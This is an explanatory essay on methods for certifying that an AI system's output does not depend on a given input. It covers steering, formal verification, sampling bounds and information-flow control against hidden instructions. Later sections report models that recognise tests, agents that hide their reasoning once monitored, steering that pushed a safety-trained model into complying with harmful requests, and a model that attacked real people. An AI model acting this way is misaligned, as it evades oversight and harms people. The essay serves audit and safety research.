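Cyberey and colleagues consider steering more robust because its two directions always agree on the sign here, while the two input tests can differ greatly, but the directions could agree because they share the same flaw. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points, whereas the steering scores have the opposite sign. The scores may reflect a real association that the models suppress when race is explicit, but no input test confirmed this, whereas the test using names did for credit scoring.

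In admissions and medical diagnosis, most models showed differences of less than one point with both methods, which Cyberey and colleagues cite as evidence that steering does not systematically exaggerate bias. But steering can miss a dependence. Stating race along with a matching name raised Qwen's acceptance rate for Black applicants by 3.18 points relative to White applicants, while the steering scores were 0.88 and 0.14.

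Steering along a gender direction might also change what the model represents about an applicant besides gender. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much of the variation in credit estimates came from each of the other variables, such as credit history. For the five most important variables, these shares changed by at most 0.01 under steering, compared with up to 0.07 when they added names. This suggests that steering had little effect on how much the estimates depended on those variables, but not that the direction represents only gender.

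The score also averages over applicants. If steering towards "female" raised the estimate for half of them and lowered it by the same amount for the other half, the slope would be zero, just as opposite effects cancel in the GCM. The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction, and Cyberey and colleagues note that some concepts do not.

### States that no prompt produces

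No real input could produce the state (2, 0) in the small network. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that adding a steering vector to a language model's activations also almost surely creates a state that no prompt could produce. This is because prompts are discrete, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space.

This theorem alone is little evidence of whether steering is misleading, because a random change too small to affect any output would almost surely miss those points too. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states are to natural ones. In their experiments on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, SipIt failed at the first token of every steered prompt. Choosing the nearest tokens mostly recovered the original prompt, and when they ran that prompt without steering, the model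 behaved normally.

A comparison of attacks shows that the gap can affect behaviour. Mishra and colleagues gave models harmful requests and forced their answers to begin with "Here". This raised Llama-3-8B's compliance rate from 3.8% to 92.8%, and steering its activations raised it to 99%. A version with additional safety training never complied, with or without the forced opening, but steering made it comply 91% of the time. That version was vulnerable to someone who could change its activations, but the result doesn't establish whether a prompt could have the same effect.

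*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this happens. The network has three hidden units and assigns an input to the positive class if their sum is above zero. The difference between the two classes' mean activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), serves as a steering vector. Adding it to the negative example (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network classifies the result as positive, but only because of the third hidden unit, which is zero for every real input. If we move the altered vector to the nearest mixture of real positive examples, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are zero and the network no longer classifies it as positive.

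Grant and colleagues found that three popular ways of changing activations all moved them away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference does not affect the later layers. The researchers suggest reporting how far the changed activations lie from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts. An auditor who finds a dependence by steering can also look for a real input that produces it, as Cyberey and colleagues did with names.

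The same uncertainty affects safety tests. Mishra and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When the company used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, it showed misaligned behaviour 8% of the time in one trial. The model may behave worse when it does not recognise a test, or steering may have put it into a state that never occurs in use.

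### Proving that no value of A matters

Formal verification uses the weights to prove a statement about every input in a stated range. To prove that A is irrelevant up to a tolerance δ, a verifier has to show that

|f(a, z) − f(a′, z)| ≤ δ

for all a, a′ and z in the range. Here f is a number the network computes without random sampling, such as a rating or the probability of an action. The verifier can join two copies of the network that share z but receive different values of A, and search for inputs that make their outputs differ by more than δ. If it finds any, it has a concrete example of dependence. If it proves that none exist, A is irrelevant throughout the range.

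*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier. Incomplete verifiers compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain the output but may be too wide to settle the question. The simplest tracks an interval for each unit. In the network with Y = h₁ − h₂, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the interval for Y is −1 to 2, and the bounds allow the two copies to differ by as much as 3. This method does not account for both units containing the same A. A method that tracks each unit as a linear function of the inputs gives Y = (A + Z) − A = Z, which proves that the difference is exactly zero.

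Complete verifiers eventually reach an answer by splitting the problem into cases. The network is linear and easy to check once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, but *n* ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that avoids splitting most of the ReLUs. Its case study was a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each.

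Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the proof to *Reluplex*, which reduces a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT to the verification problem. A version of this argument works for irrelevance. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies m conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. Let Z be the list of values, coded as 0 or 1, and let A also be 0 or 1. If tᵢ is the number of true statements in condition i, a ReLU network can compute

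cᵢ = 1 − ReLU(1 − tᵢ),
S = ReLU(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1)),
Y = ReLU(A + S − 1).

Each cᵢ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so S is 1 only if all of them hold. Y equals A when S is 1 and is 0 when S is 0. The output therefore depends on A for some z exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding irrelevance in every ReLU network would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

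### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Many real networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems, on networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The largest network, an image classifier, was also a benchmark in the 2025 competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools from that year. Two people built the second-placed tool of 2026 in two months with an AI coding assistant.

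Parameter counts can be misleading because the problems usually cover a narrow range of inputs. The competition's two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only about 70,000 parameters because their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. The models that Cyberey and colleagues audited are about 100,000 times as large. The problems for the two transformers also allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

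Memory is one obstacle to verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. They also completed a proof for an image classifier from a benchmark whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. In complete verification, however, most of the memory held values that the verifier optimises for each neuron, and their method does not split those values.

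When the input is text, the range of values to check can be very large. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible hidden instructions of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one, so verification is practical only if the range has a structure the verifier can exploit. If the range is small, the verifier can check every value. For example, if A is one of 20 names and Z is a single résumé, the verifier can test for dependence on the name, for that résumé, by computing the exact probability of a recommendation in 20 runs.

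The 2026 version of the competition's standard format can directly express a property that compares two runs of the same network, which earlier versions could not. The competition included 50 problems on whether the output of a collision-avoidance network always moves in the same direction as an input. Irrelevance also compares two runs, so existing tools could check it for small networks, such as one that scores loan applications from a few numerical fields.

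### What replaces the statistical assumptions

Shah and Peters's theorem doesn't apply to a computed difference between two prompts or a proof over a range of inputs, because neither involves inference from a sample. Neither method requires similar prompts to have similar effects, or accurate regressions on Z. A steering result is also exact as a statement about the altered network. Treating it as evidence about A requires assuming that the steering direction represents A and that the model behaves in the altered state as it would for some real input.

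A proof can be wrong if the software that produced it is faulty. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes problems designed to expose faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run a network. In borderline cases, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network.

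White-box claims also depend on knowing exactly which system was in use. The monitor needs the weights, the complete input (including any standing instructions) and the rule that turns probabilities into a decision. A company can verify these for its own system, but an outside regulator who receives a set of weights cannot tell from them alone whether those weights produced the decision under investigation.

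## Certifying that an output does not depend on an input

Companies often screen an agent's actions with several checks, such as fixed rules followed by a language model acting as a judge. The second check adds most if its errors are independent of the first one's. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this on 560 actions that a correct check would block. The rules missed 13.4% of them and one judge missed 10.5%, so with independent errors both would miss about 1.4%. Both missed the same seven actions, or 1.3%, so a test for dependence would not detect any. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so both checks could still miss an action nearly twice as often as independence predicts.

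### Reversing the hypotheses

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the dependence is at least δ, a threshold the auditor fixes in advance. Rejecting it certifies that the dependence is smaller than δ. The significance level limits the probability of a false certificate, and the power is the probability of certifying a system with little or no dependence. If the auditor collects too little data, the equivalence test will probably not give a certificate, whereas an ordinary test would give a large p-value that could be mistaken for evidence of independence.

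It is simple to certify that an average gap is small. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-5.4-mini called men back 0.11 percentage points more often than women across 48,048 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is 0.12 points and the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.31. An equivalence test checks each direction separately at the 5% level, so it rejects a gap of δ or more when this 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. With δ = 0.5 points, the audit certifies that the average gap is below half a point.

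That choice of δ still has to be justified, since half a percentage point among a million women is 5,000 callbacks. The certificate also covers only the average difference, and most of the differences within pairs cancelled out in that average. A certificate of near-independence also has to limit the differences within pairs.

### Why logs cannot support such a certificate

Suppose Z is a number between 0 and 1, and A and Y are coin tosses unrelated to Z and to each other. Y does not depend on A, so a test should certify this system. In a second system, the range of Z is divided into narrow stripes, and Y equals A in every second stripe and the opposite of A in the others, as in the earlier XOR example. Given Z, A now determines Y completely. But for any fixed test and number of records, we can make the stripes so narrow that the test certifies both systems at almost the same rate. A test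 that wrongly certifies strongly dependent systems at most 5% of the time can therefore certify the independent system at most 5% of the time.

Boeken and colleagues' topological criterion also rules out a uniform limit on false certificates for finite-precision tests. Such a limit would require the strongly dependent distributions to form a closed set, but they don't, because the striped distributions are strongly dependent and converge to an independent one.

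Two remedies from earlier sections fail here. Choosing A at random makes a test for dependence valid, but A is already a fair coin toss in this example. Assuming that the distributions of A and of Y change slowly with Z doesn't help either, because neither distribution changes with Z. The auditor would have to assume that the *effect* of A on Y changes slowly with Z. Sutherland lists an assumption of this kind, which limits how fast the joint distribution of A and Y can change. That assumption is hard to defend for prompts, where adding one "not" can reverse an instruction's effect.

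Logs can support a certificate if Z takes few enough values that they repeat. The test in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) separates conditional independence from any dependence at least δ away from it in total variation distance. If Z has K possible values and A and Y are yes-or-no variables, the number of records it needs is a constant times

max(√K/d², min(K^(7/8)/d, K^(6/7)/d^(8/7))), where d = δ/2.

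For δ = 0.1, ignoring the constant, this is about 12,600 records for 1,000 possible prompts and about 3.6 million records for a million prompts.

### No change in 3,000 cases

An auditor who can re-run the model doesn't have to wait for prompts to repeat. Suppose the auditor draws m requests at random from real use, re-runs each with A changed, and finds that the output never changes. If changing A changed the output for a share p of all requests, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). At p = 3/m, this bound is just under 5%, so the auditor can certify with 95% confidence that the share of affected requests is below 3/m.

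For m = 3,000 cases without a change, the limit is 0.1%. If the system handles ten million requests, up to 10,000 of them could still be affected. Lowering that number to ten would take three million cases without a change. A few changes don't rule out a certificate, but they weaken it. With five changes in 3,000 cases, the limit rises to about 0.35%.

The certificate covers only the changes to A that the auditor tried. To cover a list of 50 hidden instructions, the auditor can re-run every case once with each instruction, which takes 150,000 re-runs, and count a case as affected if any instruction changes the output. The 0.1% limit then applies to the whole list, but not to instructions outside it.

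The cases must also be drawn at random from the traffic the certificate covers. If the distribution of future requests differs from the sampled one by a total variation distance of τ, the limit becomes 3/m + τ. A drift of 1% would raise a limit of 0.1% to 1.1%, and testing more requests from the original distribution could not bring it below 1%.

The cases also can't be near-copies of one another. If 3,000 requests come from 30 customers who each send the same form 100 times, the auditor has tested something closer to 30 cases. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the number to divide the sample size by. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) estimated it for 19 combinations of agents and test conditions by checking whether failures clustered in the order of the runs. The largest value was 1.15, which would raise a limit of 0.1% to 0.115%. An auditor who has seen no changes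 has no failures to check for clustering, and so has to rely on how the requests were sampled.

### When the output varies between runs

The 3/m limit assumes that one re-run shows whether a case is affected. But an instruction that succeeds one time in twenty will usually fail in a single re-run. If the auditor runs each of 3,000 cases once with the instruction and it never succeeds, the 0.1% limit applies to the share of runs in which it succeeds, not the share of cases it can affect. The instruction could still work one time in twenty on 2% of cases, because it would then succeed in only 0.1% of runs (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001).

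Random variation can also change the output when A has no effect. For a yes-or-no decision, the auditor can deal with this by running each case four times, twice with each version of A. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, pair each run of one version with a run of the other, and multiply the two differences. If the probabilities of "yes" are p and q, the average product is

(p − q)².

This is never negative, so effects in opposite directions cannot cancel when the auditor averages over cases.

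Suppose the name on an application has no effect, but any two runs of the same prompt disagree 7% of the time. With 3,000 prompts and 12,000 runs, the standard error of the average product is about 0.0013, and the auditor could typically certify that the true average is below 0.0021. That bound still allows the name to reverse 0.21% of decisions outright, about twice the limit for a model without random variation, or to shift the probability of every decision by 4.6 percentage points. An auditor with the weights can avoid this noise by computing p and q directly.

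### Conditions that rarely come up

If a behaviour occurs in a share ε of cases, the chance that it appears in none of m random cases is (1 − ε)^m. With 3,000 cases, this chance is 5% for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand cases, 74% for one in ten thousand and 99.7% for one in a million.

The problem is worse if the condition that brings out the behaviour is rarer in tests than in use, as when a company tests a self-driving car on dry roads and sells it in a snowy region. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a lower bound for this situation. Let ε be the share of test cases that meet the condition, s the share in real use, and L the amount by which the condition raises the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating the harm in use from m random test cases, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

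(sL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof compares a safe model with one that behaves identically unless the condition is met. If no test case meets it, the two models give the same results, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one model. With ε = 0.0001, s = 0.2, L = 1 and 1,000 test cases, the harm in use is 20 percentage points higher for one model than for the other. The bound is 0.045, which means that no analysis of the results can bring the expected error below 4.5 percentage points for both models.

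This worst-case result assumes that nothing in the model's behaviour outside the condition reveals the problem, but Srivastava notes that typical trained models may not be like this. It also assumes that the auditor can't sample from real use. If the auditor can, s equals ε, and the bound is never more than about L/(11m). For 3,000 cases, that is at most 0.00003, so most of the difficulty comes from testing on cases that aren't sampled from real use.

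Srivastava also considers an auditor who chooses each query based on the model's earlier outputs. If the condition follows no pattern, this does not help, and the expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), where ε is now the chance that any one query meets the condition. The proof also has to assume, although the theorem does not list it, that the inputs in use are too varied for the queries to cover. If a form allows only 200 combinations of answers and the model always gives the same output for the same combination, the auditor can check them all and the error is zero. A third result is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries would reveal how some models behave in use.

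An auditor needs more cases if the behaviour appears only some of the time when the condition is met. Srivastava calculates that 2,996 cases are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one that meets a one-in-a-thousand condition. If the behaviour appears in only one in twenty of the cases that meet the condition, the auditor needs about 60,000 cases for the same chance of seeing it.

All these figures describe random requests, but attackers don't choose at random. If a hidden instruction works on one page layout in a thousand, an attacker who finds that layout can use it every time. A limit on the share of affected requests therefore provides little assurance of security against someone searching for them.

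### A model that suspects a test

Re-runs take place in a test, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it does in use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In a technical report on the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found some of these properties weakening faster than they had expected.

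In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The article also describes an OpenAI test in which agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

The model's suspicion that it is being tested is in effect part of Z, and an audit may hold it at a value that is uncommon in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of an auditor's 3,000 cases, and the output never changes. The model behaved as it would with an ordinary user in only the other 120 cases, which put the upper limit on how often the output changes at 3/120, or 2.5%. Even that may be too low, because the 120 cases that looked least like tests are not a random sample of real requests.

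A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for such an effect in Mythos 5.2's internal activations, and in 43% of audit transcripts it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company's report gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

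Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. For certification, this means that if changing the input changes the output, that is evidence against independence whatever the model suspects, but an unchanged output is evidence for independence only if the model's suspicion that it is in a simulation doesn't affect the result.

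An employer can avoid the problem by hiding the names of randomly chosen applicants during live use. The same approach should not be used to test for dependence on hidden instructions, because it would mean planting attacks in a system that makes real payments.

### Independence by construction

Instead of testing a finished system, its designers can make sure that the component that produces Y never receives A. Suppose this component receives only Z and some fresh random numbers U that are independent of A and Z together, so that Y = g(Z, U). Then

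p(y | a, z) = P(g(z, U) = y).

The right side does not involve a, so A and Y are conditionally independent given Z. This holds for any model, distribution of inputs or attacker, even under the rarest conditions and even if the model behaves differently when an input looks like a test. For example, if software removes the name from each résumé before the model reads it, the rating cannot depend on the name given the rest of the résumé.

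The guarantee holds only if nothing else carries A. Software that deletes the name from the text of a résumé may leave it in the email address or the file name, just as Abbas and colleagues' first attempt to change dates left the originals in the titles. The model may have memorised the applicant's résumé in training, in which case its weights carry the name. People can also reintroduce A afterwards. If a manager who sees the names asks the model for a second opinion whenever a woman gets a high rating, the ratings on file may depend on gender even though the model never saw it. An auditor can check for such routes by inspecting the system, without assuming anything about how similar prompts behave.

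### Controlling what an agent may read

An agent has to read untrusted pages to be useful, so its designers can't simply withhold them. They can keep those pages away from particular decisions. Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, attaches a label to each piece of data that records where it came from, and restricts what labelled data may influence. Two systems published in 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply it to language-model agents. CaMeL divides the work roughly as follows:

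1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the retrieved text and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. The software that runs the program records the sources of every value. A value computed from several others inherits all their sources.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the sources against a fixed rule and blocks the call if they break it.

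Let A be the retrieved text, Z the user's request and Y the program. Y is independent of A given Z by construction, so an instruction hidden in the retrieved text cannot add a payment to the program. The account number in a payment to Alice still depends on retrieved text, as it should, but the rule in step 4 can require that account numbers come from the user's contact list rather than a web page. Defences based on measuring influence could not distinguish between sources in this way.

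The retrieved text can still affect which calls take place if the program contains a choice, such as "if the meeting is cancelled, email Bob". Designers can reduce this effect by restricting what the second model may report. If it can only pick one of k answers, and the retrieved text reaches the action in no other way, the conditional mutual information between the text and the action is at most log₂ k bits. (Conditional mutual information measures how much information two variables share once a third is known, and is zero exactly when the two are conditionally independent given the third.) For a yes-or-no answer, the limit is one bit, which is still enough for an attacker who only wants the email sent.

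This protection makes the agent less useful. If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a website, the program has to depend on the website, so the agent must either refuse the task or give up the guarantee. Tasks of this kind caused all of MELON's false alarms. The guarantee also does not cover text that the agent writes for the user. A summary of a web page has to depend on the page, so text on the page can still persuade the user, through the summary, to buy something.

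### Limiting dependence with noise

When some dependence on A is unavoidable, designers can add enough randomness to keep it below a stated size. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. It requires that for every output y, every z, and any two values a and a′,

Q(y | a, z) ≤ e^κ Q(y | a′, z),

where Q(y | a, z) is the probability of the output y and κ is a number the designer chooses. (The privacy literature calls it ε, which in this section already stands for the share of rare cases.) No change to A can then multiply the probability of any output by more than e^κ. With κ = 0.1, an action that has a probability of 1% under one version of A has at most a 1.11% probability under any other.

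The same condition limits conditional mutual information, which is the average of

log [p(y | a, z) / p(y | z)].

Since p(y | z) is an average of Q(y | a′, z) over the values a′ that occur, it is at least e^(−κ) Q(y | a, z). The ratio Q(y | a, z) / p(y | z) is therefore at most e^κ, so its logarithm and the average of that logarithm are at most κ. The proof requires the noise to be independent of A and Z, but it holds however A and Z are distributed. It therefore gives a certificate with a stated δ without using test data.

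Randomizing the output makes it less accurate. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no answer that may depend on A in any way, and the software reverses the answer at random with probability r. The condition holds if (1 − r)/r is at most e^κ. The software therefore has to reverse 27% of answers for κ = 1 and 47.5% for κ = 0.1, which is close to replacing the model with a coin toss.

Restricting A's influence before adding noise reduces the amount of noise needed. For example, one model could rate a résumé without seeing the name, and a second model that sees the name could be allowed to adjust the rating by at most one point in either direction. Two names could then lead to ratings at most two points apart. To hide that difference with κ = 0.1, the standard method still adds noise with a standard deviation of about 28 points, which is far too much for a rating out of 100. Repeated use weakens the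 guarantee further because the limits add up. If a system makes ten decisions about the same applicant with fresh noise each time, the combined limit is 10κ.

### Proxies that remain

Neither withholding A nor adding noise removes what Z reveals about A. If a model rates a résumé with the name removed, the rating is independent of the name conditional on the rest of the résumé, but the rest may mention a women's rugby team. The guarantee then holds but is of little use to someone worried about discrimination against women.

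Designers can add the proxies to A and withhold those too. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, leaving out hobbies and similar markers made gender much harder to infer, but an employer who withholds them can no longer reward an applicant for captaining a team. Designers first have to find subtler proxies, such as word choice, and that requires testing whether the remaining information depends on gender.
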